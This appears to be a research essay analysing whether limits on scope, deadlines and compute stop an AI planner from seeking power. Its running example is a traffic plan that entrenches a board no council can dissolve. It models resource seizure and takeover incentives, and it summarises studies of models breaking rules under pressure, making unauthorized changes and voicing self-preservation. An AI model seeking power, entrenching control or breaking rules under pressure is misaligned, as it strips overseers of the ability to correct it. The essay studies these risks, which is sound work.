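If the baseline is the city as it is today, ordinary growth counts as a departure from it, and the planner has a reason to prevent that growth. A better baseline might be the city as it would have been without the plan, but then somebody has to predict how the city would have developed over ten years.

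Perhaps the hardest choice is what the penalty should measure. Suppose it counts physical changes and subtracts 0.1 points for each rebuilt junction. On the earlier scale, where meeting the target is worth 100 points, the ordinary plan with 300 junctions falls from 70 to 40, and the version with the board falls from 85 to 55. The board involves only a few signatures, so it adds nothing to the penalty and keeps its 15-point advantage. A stronger penalty doesn't help. At 0.3 points per junction, both plans lose 90 points and score worse than doing nothing.

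Later researchers have proposed measures based on what remains possible. One, *relative reachability*, penalizes an action for making other states of the world harder to reach. This looks more promising for the board, because a city with a board that no council can dissolve cannot go back to running its own streets. But a bypass is also hard to unbuild, and nobody wants to be able to reverse the saving of a life. The measure would still need a criterion for which lost possibilities matter. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this field, calls the approach promising but finds many problems in "even defining" low impact and in putting it into practice.

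Drexler would also use his approval models to identify which side effects to penalize, since a model of what people approve of implies a model of what they consider significant. He concedes that the criteria for approval may be fairly straightforward for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. A ten-year plan for a city is surely closer to the second kind.

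Recent evidence suggests that AI systems are poor at recognizing side effects. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tests them as judges of long computer tasks. GPT-5.5 correctly identified 77.7 percent of critical mistakes but only 24.1 percent of bad side effects, which was still the best side-effect result among the ten judges. Two judges identified no side effects. The test required the exact type of mistake, so a judge may sometimes have noticed a problem but mislabeled it. But a system that penalizes side effects specifically has to recognize them as side effects.

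Side effects are easier to check for in a small, well-defined setting. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 AI models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The researchers had specified what each task authorized, so a program could check the record for every unauthorized change. In 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the model also made an unauthorized change. Across all runs, the rate of such changes was 38.8 percent for ambiguous requests and averaged 8.4 percent for the rest. Many of these cases were probably misunderstandings rather than clever ways of doing the job, so they are weak evidence about maximizers. They do show that a model can exceed even a tiny assignment and still get full marks for success.

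Nobody could write an equally complete list of authorized changes for a city. Even in software, the usual declarations of what a tool can change are loose. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other programs, a tool's makers can label it read-only or destructive, but the specification calls these labels advisory, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out. The paragraphs in a forty-page plan have no such labels.

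### No points for extra buckets

Limiting a goal's scope still removes an important incentive to do ever more. Soares notes that the broom didn't get a point for every bucket it poured. If it had, more water would always have been worth more, and the obvious strategy would have been to pour as much as possible. Under its actual goal, filling a second cauldron is worth nothing. All the broom's extra effort comes from trying to make it slightly more likely that the one cauldron is full.

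Limiting the quantity that counts also removes the reason to gamble on a tiny chance of a huge payoff. Suppose an agent gets one point per paperclip and can choose between nine certain paperclips and a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹. The gamble has an expected value of 10, so a maximizer takes it. If only the first nine paperclips count, the gamble is practically worthless. Likewise, a traffic planner with a fixed target has no reason to risk the whole programme for a tiny chance of abolishing road deaths everywhere.

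Arbital's *Limited AGI* adds that a system with tasks of limited scope may need only limited material and cognitive powers. Its developers can try to avoid giving it abilities it doesn't need, such as the ability to rebuild a continent. According to the article, this is harder than it looks, because greater powers are useful for so many purposes that developers would have to suppress the search for them throughout the system.

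Limited scope also makes a penalty on resource use much more effective. With a penalty of 0.001 points per check, the planner with a single job to finish stopped after two checks. A broom that loses 0.001 points per bucket but gets a full point for each one gains a net 0.999 points every time, so it will keep pouring as long as there is water.

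## Does a completion deadline remove the reason to gather power?

Even a broom that earns a point for every bucket can pour only so much water before 1pm, but it might pour more if it first spent time enchanting other brooms to help. Whether enchanting them helps depends on how fast the brooms multiply and how much time is left. A short enough completion deadline should therefore remove the reason to gather resources, and the question is how short it has to be.

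When an AI writes a plan for people to carry out, those people gather any power the plan calls for. They might spend the first few years acquiring money, staff or legal authority before starting on the actual job.

### How long gathering takes to pay off

Suppose a project starts with a stock of resources R, say one machine. While the machines build more machines, the stock grows at a constant rate g. At time s they all stop building and start on the job, and each does one unit of work a day until the deadline T. The stock has grown to R × e^(gs) by then, and T − s days are left, so

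work done = R × e^(gs) × (T − s)

Switching later means more machines but less time to use them. The rate at which the total changes as s increases is

R × e^(gs) × [g(T − s) − 1]

This is positive as long as more than 1/g remains before the deadline, and negative after that. The best switching time is therefore

s = T − 1/g

If T is shorter than 1/g, the project should start work at once. A machine that spends a moment building more capacity loses that moment's work, and the extra capacity takes 1/g to make up the loss. Anything that grows at rate g doubles every 0.693/g, so 1/g is about 1.44 doubling times.

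If the stock of machines doubles every year, a new machine needs a little over 17 months to do as much work as went into building it, so a one-month job gives no reason to build more. A week of building would use up nearly a quarter of the month and enlarge the stock by 1.3 percent. If the stock doubles every day, a new machine needs only 1.44 days, and a 30-day project that starts with one machine should spend about its first 28.6 days building more. It then has roughly 395 million machines, which in the remaining day and a half do about 19 million times as much work as the original machine could have done in the whole month.

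Both projects have a month, so we can learn little from the length of a deadline until we know how fast resources can grow. Over the traffic plan's ten years, gathering resources first helps only if they grow by more than about 10 percent a year. A city that earns 5 percent on its investments has a payback time of 20 years and should start on the junctions right away. Software can grow much faster, because copying a program takes minutes if there are machines to run it on. A plan that relies on AI agents for most of its work could have a payback time of days.

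Power can also arrive all at once. Suppose a first step takes d days and multiplies the rate of work by m. It is worth taking if m(T − d) is greater than T, which means

T > d × m/(m − 1)

If taking over a computing centre takes a week and makes the project ten times as fast, it saves time on any job that would otherwise take more than 7.8 days. With a larger speedup, this threshold falls towards the week spent on the takeover. A deadline is therefore much better at ruling out slow accumulation of power than a quick seizure, which it excludes only when the seizure would take up nearly all the time available.

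### When a fixed amount of work is enough

In the calculation so far, more work is always better, but most clients want a particular job done. Suppose the job needs 20 machine-days, and the project again starts with one machine and can double its number of machines daily.

| Deadline | What the project has to do |
|---|---|
| 30 days | Nothing special: one machine finishes in 20 days |
| 10 days | Gather for about 1.2 days, then work |
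| 6 days | Gather for about 2.5 days, then work |
| 5 days | Impossible: the most it can do is 17 machine-days |

With a month available, the project doesn't need a second machine. If the deadline is cut to ten days, the planner has to gather more resources to finish on time, and if it is cut to six, the planner has to gather even more. A tighter deadline can create the incentive it was supposed to remove. To avoid this, the client has to either allow enough time to do the job with the resources already at hand or set a deadline too short for anyone to meet.

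The fixed target also loses much of its effect if the planner doesn't know how much work the job needs and, like the broom, maximizes its chance of finishing. The best plan is then again to gather power until 1/g before the deadline.

Even a maximizer would probably start earlier than the formula implies. A project that leaves everything to the last day and a half would fail if a court order delayed it by two days, and people might well go to court over 395 million machines. These are good reasons for restraint, but they depend on what the planner expects could go wrong, and a planner that expected no resistance would not have them.

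### Milk as soon as possible

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes a case in which the need for speed seems to remove any reason to gather power. He imagines a superintelligent system whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. He argues that the system has no need to improve its own mind, invent new technology or hoard resources, and that doing any of these would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

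The same model can test this. If the job needs an amount of work W, the finishing time is

s + W / (R × e^(gs))

Gathering resources first finishes the job sooner only if W/R is greater than 1/g, meaning the job would take longer with the resources at hand than those resources take to yield an equal amount of new ones.

Gallow is right about the milk. If the errand takes 20 minutes, gathering resources helps only if the system can double them in less than 14 minutes. But if the system is asked to eradicate a disease as soon as possible, the work might take 50 years with existing laboratories. If it can double its resources every two years, the fastest plan is to gather them for about 8.2 years and then do the work, finishing about 11 years after the start instead of 50. The milk argument therefore depends on the errand being short, and very little on the words "as soon as possible".

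Asking for speed may do some harm, because it makes running a red light more attractive, as well as taking a neighbor's car instead of waiting for the bus. Unlike a ten-minute deadline, it also sets no time after which further checking is useless, so a system that has delivered the milk could keep verifying the delivery.

### Formal models of power-seeking

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to formalize the claim that capable agents tend to seize resources. Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and some actions require particular resources. Each region's final state gets a score, and the agent picks the feasible sequence of actions with the highest total score.

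The main results concern a region whose state doesn't affect the agent's score. Such a region may offer what the paper calls a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that needs some resources at first but returns them and produces more. The paper's example is solar panels. If the extra resources would let the agent get a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. This still holds when the region matters somewhat to the agent, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most the agent could lose in the region.

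Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world made of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions that affect its score. It can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit. If there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, it burns every bit, or all but one, in a region that doesn't affect its score. In regions that do, it turns almost every bit to 1 or burns it.

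In this model, only the final state counts and the agent may take as many steps as it likes. A deadline would change the result. Suppose there are two regions of 100 bits each. The agent ignores the first and wants to turn the second from 0s into 1s. It starts with no energy. In each step, it can burn one bit and flip one bit in each region, but it can't use new energy until the next step.

With a single step, burning is pointless because the energy comes too late. With 11 steps, the agent has a use for only ten of the first region's 100 bits. It needs 101 steps before all of them are worth burning.

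The paper argues that anyone who expects a powerful agent to leave people alone must show that the agent would gain too little from the resources in their region to justify taking them. It finds this implausible for the Earth, where a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 100 million joules in plants and other living matter. A deadline does make some resources not worth taking. For example, a solar panel that needs a year to return the energy used to make it would be a net loss for a one-month project. But on the same figures, burning what already grows on a piece of land yields as much energy as ten days of perfectly collected sunlight, so an agent with a short deadline would have more reason to burn a forest than to build solar panels.

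Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, include time in their model through a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future counts for γ^t of its value, so at γ = 0.5 a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of its value. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure a position's power by calculating how well an agent could do from there, averaged across many possible reward functions. They then ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

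At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next state. If every state's reward has the same distribution, an action that leads to many later options has no advantage over one that leads to a dead end. The most widely applicable results are for γ = 1, where only the long-run average reward matters. An optimal agent then tends to move towards the parts of the world that offer more lasting possibilities and to avoid being shut down. In Pac-Man, for example, if the ghosts catch the player, the game stays on the "game over" screen, so most reward functions make it better to stay alive.

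The results in between are weaker. Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal at every discount rate γ, but only in environments with symmetries that they describe as hard to satisfy. They only conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. The theorems are also about perfectly optimal behaviour, and they are based on how many reward functions make keeping options open optimal, not on which ones developers are likely to choose.

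Short-sightedness may change the kind of power an agent seeks. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that how much an action seeks power depends on the discount rate, and suggests that greedier policies may tend to accumulate short-term power while far-sighted ones accumulate long-term power. An agent planning a one-year traffic project might find emergency powers useful, whereas one planning a ten-year project might prefer control of the permanent road-safety board.

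Discounting is a poor substitute for a deadline, however. Suppose the machine-building project has no deadline but discounts future work at a continuous rate r. If it starts work at time s and carries on forever, the total is worth

R × e^((g − r)s) / r

When g is greater than r, this grows without limit as s increases, so gathering for a little longer is always better. A project that discounts at 10 percent a year and can double its resources every year would never start the job. With a deadline, the same project has to stop gathering 1/g years before the end.

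### The day after the deadline

The 30-day project that spent 28.6 days gathering resources leaves 395 million machines standing on day 31. Dismantling them before the deadline would take time from the job, and dismantling them afterwards would gain it nothing. A goal that ends at the deadline also gives no weight to damage after it. Arbital's broom, which could fill the cauldron by 1pm and then destroy the world, is an extreme version of the same problem.

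The planner also gains by delaying harm and expense until after the deadline. Suppose the city spends $20 million a year resurfacing roads. A plan that cancels this for the last five years frees $100 million, enough for another 100 junctions. If the roads stay just safe enough until the end of year ten, the plan scores higher, even though potholes cause accidents in year eleven. A loan with its first repayment in year eleven would be attractive for the same reason. The planner picks these options *because* the harm and expense fall outside the period that counts, whereas the lorries in the next town were a side effect of where the bypass went.

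The department could count results over forty years instead of ten, so that the potholes reduce the plan's score. But if forty years of benefits count as well, gathered resources have four times as long to produce them, and the growth rate needed to justify gathering falls from 10 percent a year to 2.5 percent. Shortening the horizon would weaken the reason to gather power, but the score would then leave out more of the later damage.

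Counting only the harms after year ten might soften this trade-off. The planner would have to account for the potholes but would get no credit for benefits in year thirty. But long-term control could still help it prevent the harms, so its plan might include the board.

### What agents do when they are short of time

The payback model describes a planner that calculates, but experiments with current AI agents mostly concern a cruder response to deadlines, breaking a rule when the permitted method isn't working.

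*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 language models simulated jobs in four risky fields. One was "self-proliferation", which includes acquiring resources, copying oneself and dominating other agents. In each of 979 scenarios, the model had two tools that were supposed to complete the task. Its instructions forbade one and described the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returned an error message reporting a fault in the underlying system, which the model couldn't fix.

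The researchers then send up to 12 messages that gradually increase the pressure on the model. They test six kinds of pressure, including threats to the model's survival, financial losses and lack of time. In the time version, the deadline shrinks from more than six months away to less than an hour.

The models used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6 percent of scenarios without pressure and 46.9 percent by the end of the messages. Under pressure, OpenAI's o3 had the lowest rate, at 10.5 percent, up from 2.2 percent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 79.0 percent, up from 37.1 percent. When asked, the models identified the tool as forbidden in more than 99 percent of cases, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain their use of it.

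These averages pool all six kinds of pressure. Sehwag and colleagues report that every kind raised the rate, but even their time messages change more than the date. The messages also describe worse consequences of delay and closer monitoring, and their senders rise from automated notices to senior executives. A model under full pressure also gets up to 13 rounds in which it could make a forbidden call, compared with one in the baseline, so the extra chances may explain some of the increase. Pressure itself does seem to matter, since more than 90 percent of GPT-4o's forbidden calls came immediately after a new message.

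The permitted route in *PropensityBench* never works, so the test resembles the five-day row of the table above, where the honest options are to fail or to say that the job is impossible. The test also gives the model a one-step shortcut. It is therefore informative about quick seizures but almost useless for studying slow accumulation, because an agent that would never build up resources over months may still take them if a single command is enough. The average rate under pressure was 52.8 percent in the self-proliferation scenarios, compared with 34.1 percent in biosecurity.

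Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, adapted existing tests of travel planning, web browsing and tool use, and added a medical scenario. They set rules that conflicted with what the user wanted, and measured the share of applicable rules that each agent followed. For GPT-4o, that share fell from 0.711 under low pressure to 0.545 under high pressure, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it fell from 0.692 to 0.468. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 0.609 to 0.690, because the measure counted goals reached by breaking the rules. Gemini's success rate fell from 0.663 to 0.585, even though it also broke a larger share of the rules.

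One of their cases involves a deadline. The user urgently needed to reach Tokyo by nine in the morning, and the agent had a strict rule against air travel. The agent found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, tried some alternatives and then decided to book a flight "as an exception". When the researchers removed the urgent wording but still left no permitted route, the agent apologized and explained that none was available. This case comes closer than anything else in either study to isolating time pressure, but it is one example, and the overall figures mix deadlines with broken tools, tight budgets and emotional appeals.

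Jiang and Tang also tried keeping signals of urgency and the frustrations of the task from reaching the part of the agent that makes decisions. This reduced the fall in rule-following from 0.224 to 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 0.166 to 0.146 for GPT-4o. Asking GPT-4o to first criticize its own plan made the fall slightly larger. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may respond differently.

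Some evidence suggests that agents respond more to urgent language than to the time they have left. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) put language models into timed negotiations. Agents that got a short reminder at every turn to act with urgency closed more deals than agents that saw a numerical countdown, and those did better than agents that were told the time limit only once. The agents coped well when the limit was a number of turns.

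The study counted deals and didn't look at risky methods, so it doesn't show whether the reminders would also have led to more broken rules. But a model that makes so little use of a countdown is unlikely to be working out how long extra power would take to be worth the effort of gathering it. If the transport department marks its request "urgent", that word could affect the plan more than the ten-year deadline does.

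## How much optimization can a fixed compute budget put into a plan?

A goal's scope and deadline affect which plans score well, but a compute budget does not. If the permanent road-safety board gives the traffic programme its best chance of success, it does so whether the planner has $50 worth of computing or $50 million. A small budget can only stop the planner before it finds the best plan, so the protection depends on how hard the dangerous plans are to find.

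Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a way to measure this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He ranks all possible outcomes by preference and asks what share of them are at least as good as the one achieved. The smaller the share, the more optimization:

bits of optimization = log₂(1 / share of options at least as good)

An outcome in the top half has at least 1 bit of optimization, one in the top quarter has at least 2, and one in the top 1/1,024 has at least 10. The same measure works for plans if we rank them by expected utility.

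The number of bits means little without a baseline. Even an ordinary forty-page traffic plan has an enormous number of bits compared with random strings of letters, because almost none of those strings are English. A more useful baseline is the set of drafts the planner would write if nobody selected among them.

Bits measure the result of a search, not the work that went into it. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post complained that the measure ignores the number of trials, and another distinguished power, which shows in the result, from effort, which depends on the search method. In a later discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, someone replied that the measure already accounts for computation, since an AI system that runs out of memory before it finishes achieves nothing. That is true, but two planners that reach the same plan get the same number of bits even if one needed a million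 times more computation. A compute budget limits effort, so we need to know how many bits a given amount of effort can produce.

### Picking the best of many drafts

The simplest way to use a compute budget is to write *n* drafts independently, score them all and keep the best. The best draft will typically be in about the top 1/*n* of everything the planner might have written, so this method gives about log₂(*n*) bits of optimization. A thousand drafts give about 10 bits, two thousand give about 11, and a million give only about 20.

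Engineers use this method, called *best-of-n*, to get better answers from language models. They often describe its effect by the *KL divergence*, which measures how far selection moves the output away from what the model would have written anyway. The usual formula, with natural logarithms, is

divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking the drafts from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Selection multiplies the probability of a draft of rank *u* by n × u^(n−1), and the formula is the average of the logarithm of that factor over the winning drafts. With one draft, there is nothing to select, so the divergence is 0. With 1,000 drafts, it is 5.9 nats, or about 8.5 bits.

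The derivation assumes that drafts never tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. For example, if a planner can write only two plans and writes each half the time, picking the better one shifts its output by at most 1 bit, but the formula's value keeps growing with the number of drafts.

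The factor n × u^(n−1) is never larger than *n*, so best-of-n can make a plan at most *n* times as likely as it was before selection. Quantilizers rely on a similar bound. Suppose the board appears in one draft in 10,000, and a draft that includes it always wins. With ten drafts, the department has a 0.1 percent chance of getting a plan with the board in it. With 1,000 drafts, the chance is 9.5 percent. But if the board appears in one draft in ten, ten drafts already give a 65 percent chance. A limit on drafts therefore keeps such a plan unlikely only if the planner rarely produces it before selection.

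The best score also rises more and more slowly as drafts are added, at least if scores follow a bell curve. With an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10, the best of 1,000 drafts scores about 82, and another 999,000 drafts add only about 16 points. Mroueh and Nitsure show in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the improvement is bounded by a multiple of the square root of the divergence if very high scores are about as rare as on a bell curve, or rarer. Plans may not satisfy that condition. If one draft in 100,000 contains a scheme that works a hundred times better than the rest, a larger budget may add little until it is large enough to find that scheme, and then add a great deal at once.

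Choosing the highest-scoring plan favours whatever the scoring model measures. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) stress in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that the method depends critically on the quality of that model. Suppose each score is the plan's true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of the winner's apparent advantage will then be error, whether the planner writes ten drafts or ten million. A larger budget increases the apparent advantage, so the absolute size of the error grows too.

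### Fifty steps with ten options each

Best-of-n is a poor way to build a plan because it discards all the information in the rejected drafts. Suppose a plan has 50 steps with ten options each, which gives 10⁵⁰ possible plans. Suppose also that each option adds a fixed amount to the score, regardless of the choices made at other steps. The planner can then compare the ten options for one step, keep the best and move on to the next.

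Suppose a plan has 50 steps with 10 options each, and a planner can score each step independently. After 50 × 10 = 500 evaluations, it has found the best of 10⁵⁰ possible plans, which is log₂(10⁵⁰), or about 166 bits of optimization. Picking the best of 500 complete plans drawn at random would give about 9 bits. Random sampling would need about 10⁵⁰ evaluations to match the stepwise method.

Random drafting gains one bit each time the budget doubles. The stepwise planner gains 3.3 bits for every ten evaluations, so doubling its budget doubles its bits until it runs out of steps. The log₂(*n*) ceiling holds for random drafting but not for the stepwise planner, so a department that knows only how much computing it paid for can't tell whether the ceiling applies.

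Parts of a real traffic plan can be optimized separately in this way. The design of a roundabout in the north of the city has almost no effect on crashes at a junction in the south. If each of the 300 junctions has ten possible designs, 3,000 evaluations may be enough to choose nearly the best design for every one. The junctions share a limited amount of money, but the planner can handle much of that constraint by penalizing each design for every dollar it costs and raising the penalty until the total cost fits the budget.

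Suppose one of the 50 steps is to protect the programme from future councils, and its ten options range from a publicity campaign to the permanent board. The planner can find the board by comparing the ten options, which takes 3.3 bits of optimization. A compute budget small enough to prevent this would prevent nearly all useful planning. A compute limit would do much more to prevent a 50-step conspiracy that works only if every step fits all the others.

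### Steps that depend on one another

Many steps interact. For example, a bypass changes how much traffic each junction carries, so the best junction design may depend on whether the city builds the bypass. Suppose the 50 steps fall into separate groups, and the planner has to compare every combination of options within each group.

| Steps in each group | Evaluations needed for the best plan |
|---|---|
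| 1 | 500 |
| 2 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 1 million |
| 10 | 50 billion |
| 50 | 10⁵⁰ |

The pattern of the interactions also matters. If each step affects only the next one, the planner can score the 4,900 pairs of options for neighbouring steps and find the best chain with simple addition. Route finders use the same kind of structure, because the best way from a junction to the destination doesn't depend on how the driver reached the junction.

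In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994), Tom Bylander studied how hard planning is when the steps can interact in any way. His model describes the world as a list of facts that may be true or false. Each action requires some facts to hold and changes others. He proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is *PSPACE-complete*, which roughly means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. No known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Part of the difficulty is that even 50 facts allow 2⁵⁰ states of the world, about a million billion, and the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them.

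Such results apply to the worst case. Bylander also found easier cases, such as problems in which actions have no preconditions. A planner with good rules of thumb may solve a particular problem quickly even if the general problem is intractable, and a client may accept a good plan that isn't the best one. So the department can't conclude from Bylander's theorem that its own problem is too hard to solve with an hour of computing.

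In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) propose *bounded optimality* as a standard for planners with limited resources. An agent meets it by running the program that does best on its particular machine in its particular environment. They observe that much AI theory studied programs that eventually find the right answer, which isn't much use if a chess program takes 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move. A program that tries to choose the most useful calculations has a related problem, because choosing them also takes time.

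This standard applies to the program, not to any single action it takes. In the 50-step example, random drafting gets 9 bits and stepwise comparison gets 166, though both could run on the same computer with the same budget. To know the most a budget could achieve, the department would have to know what the best possible program could do with it. Russell and Subramanian construct provably optimal programs for a simple class of machines and illustrate them with a model of an automated mail-sorting facility. Nobody has done anything similar for a planner that writes about whole cities.

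The work of finding a good program doesn't count against the budget either. Yudkowsky makes a related point about the chess computer Deep Blue, which its programmers built once but which had to search again in each game. For a modern planner, much of the search may already have happened in training.

### Looking further ahead

Even a planner that searches efficiently has to predict the effects of its plans, and small errors grow with time. Suppose the error in its traffic forecast starts at 1 percent and doubles every year, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 50 percent. The forecast lasts log₂(50 / 1), or about 5.6 years. If the starting error is ten times smaller, at 0.1 percent, the forecast lasts about 9 years, which is 3.3 years longer.

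That accuracy may take a lot of computation. When a planner averages the results of random simulations, the sampling error shrinks with the square root of their number, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many simulations. On these assumptions, each hundredfold increase in the budget adds another 3.3 years. More computation also can't make up for facts that nobody has measured, so at some point a larger budget may add nothing.

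In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman use this kind of reasoning to argue that AI systems will have less of an advantage in long-term strategy than in engineering. They claim that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the horizon grows, and that beyond some point a sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They compare this to weather forecasting, where elaborate models do best over days or weeks and then lose their advantage.

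Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army entrance tests. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.2 for those who became doctors. They argue that the chief executives should have scored much higher if cognitive skill were the key to long-term leadership. This is fairly weak evidence, because companies choose their leaders for experience, contacts and many other qualities, and the tests were not designed to measure skill at planning over a decade.

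A more basic objection is that a small advantage in prediction can matter a lot. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy may win because of it, even if neither can forecast next month. One reader commented under the essay that an AI system needs only one long-term strategy that beats human ones, so a general tendency towards diminishing returns doesn't settle the matter. Some things are also predictable over long periods. A planner can confidently predict that drivers in year eight will still take longer to stop at higher speeds, even though it can't predict which junction will have a fatal crash on a particular day that year.

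Planners can also choose steps that make prediction less necessary. Suppose the technical side of the traffic programme has an 85 percent chance of working, and in each of the ten years there is a 1.9 percent chance that the council will cancel it. The overall chance of success is then

0.85 × 0.981¹⁰ ≈ 0.70

If the board removes the risk of cancellation, the chance rises to 0.85. To work this out, the planner needs only a rough estimate of how often councils cancel things, not a prediction of any particular election. Barak and Edelman expect this sort of simple rule to work as well as anything over long periods. Limits on prediction are therefore a reason against intricate plans that depend on a long chain of events, but a much weaker reason against taking control. They may even make control more attractive, because a planner that controls events has less need to predict them.

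Barak and Edelman classify bridge design as a short-term task, even though the bridge will stand for decades, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. By that criterion, designing the junctions in the traffic plan is mostly short-term work, while the strategy for keeping the programme going is long-term. More compute would probably improve the junctions more than the strategy.

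### What larger budgets have bought

Current AI systems usually get more done with more computation. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this effect by giving AI agents the same tasks with different limits on *tokens*, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8 percent of its narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25 percent.

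AISI also estimated the length of the tasks that the best models could complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For cybersecurity, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. So 20 times the budget allowed tasks 7 times as long. If the same pattern held between those two budgets, each doubling would lengthen the tasks by a bit more than half. This is a far better return than the one extra bit a random search gets for doubling its budget, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

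AISI found that performance on two simulated networks built for testing cyberattacks rose by a similar amount each time the token budget was multiplied by the same factor, with no sign of a plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. Newer models also did much better with the same budget, so a cap that restricts one generation of planners may not restrict the next. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in an attack on a corporate network, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8.

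More computation doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model reached a plateau within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and do little where feedback is weak or absent. A traffic planner can check its arithmetic and simulate a junction, but it can't test in advance whether the council will stick to the plan for ten years.

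Mathematical proofs are at the other extreme, because a program can check every line. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI models 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. Bloom picked problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

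The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68 problems for a total of more than $220,000. In the original test, it had made one attempt at each problem, for a total of about $20,000. It disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, which cost between $47 and $271 each. The successful runs on three other problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so the $300 limit would have stopped all of them. On 56 of the remaining problems, 172 completed attempts produced nothing.

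The extra attempts varied in their set-up, and some problems got more attempts than others, so these figures don't precisely measure how results depend on spending. But a fixed budget worked unevenly. The same $300 produced a result worth publishing on two problems and no verified proof on 66. The budget also didn't determine what the solutions looked like. On a first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs of that one conjecture used three distinct arguments.

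The cap may also make the models look worse at mathematics than they are, because they had to write their proofs in Lean, a formal language. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an AI-generated proof of another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The results also became outdated quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through a single release of proofs by OpenAI, so it would have been wrong to conclude in September that those 17 were beyond AI.

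### When longer thinking changes the answer

A larger budget can also change the kind of answer a model gives. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. Some were simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details. With longer reasoning, Anthropic's Claude models became more distracted by the details, while OpenAI's reasoning models resisted them but relied too much on familiar ways of framing a problem. In tests related to AI risk, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned for longer.

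The researchers designed the tasks to expose such failures, so the results don't suggest that longer reasoning usually makes things worse. A statement about self-preservation is also very different from a plan to achieve it. But the results undermine the assumption that a planner with more time will produce the same plan with fewer mistakes.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by some of the same researchers, examines whether models fail in a consistent direction or more or less at random. It repeats tasks many times and splits the model's error into *bias*, which is the same in every run, and *variance*, which changes from run to run. It defines *incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance. A planner that always overestimates the benefit of a bypass by 10 lives has an incoherence of 0. If its estimates were instead 10 lives too high half the time and 10 too low the other half,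 its incoherence would be 1.

On all the tasks and models in the study, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. This is mildly reassuring if the fear is that a planner with more time will pursue some hidden aim more consistently. The plans can still improve, because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, and that share can grow while total error shrinks. And if a department asks for many drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, more variation between drafts can put the chosen draft's score further above the average.

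### How much thinking fits into an hour

The department has limited the planner to one hour, and how much computation this allows depends on the machines. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second, a fairly ordinary speed for current commercial services. In an hour it writes 360,000 tokens, or about 270,000 English words. A person reading at 240 words a minute would need almost 19 hours to finish.

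If the model writes complete forty-page plans of 20,000 words each, it can finish about 13 in the hour. Choosing the best of them gives less than 4 bits of optimization, even if scoring takes no time. If it instead compares options one step at a time, at 500 tokens per evaluation, it can make the 500 evaluations in the earlier example in about 42 minutes and get 166 bits.

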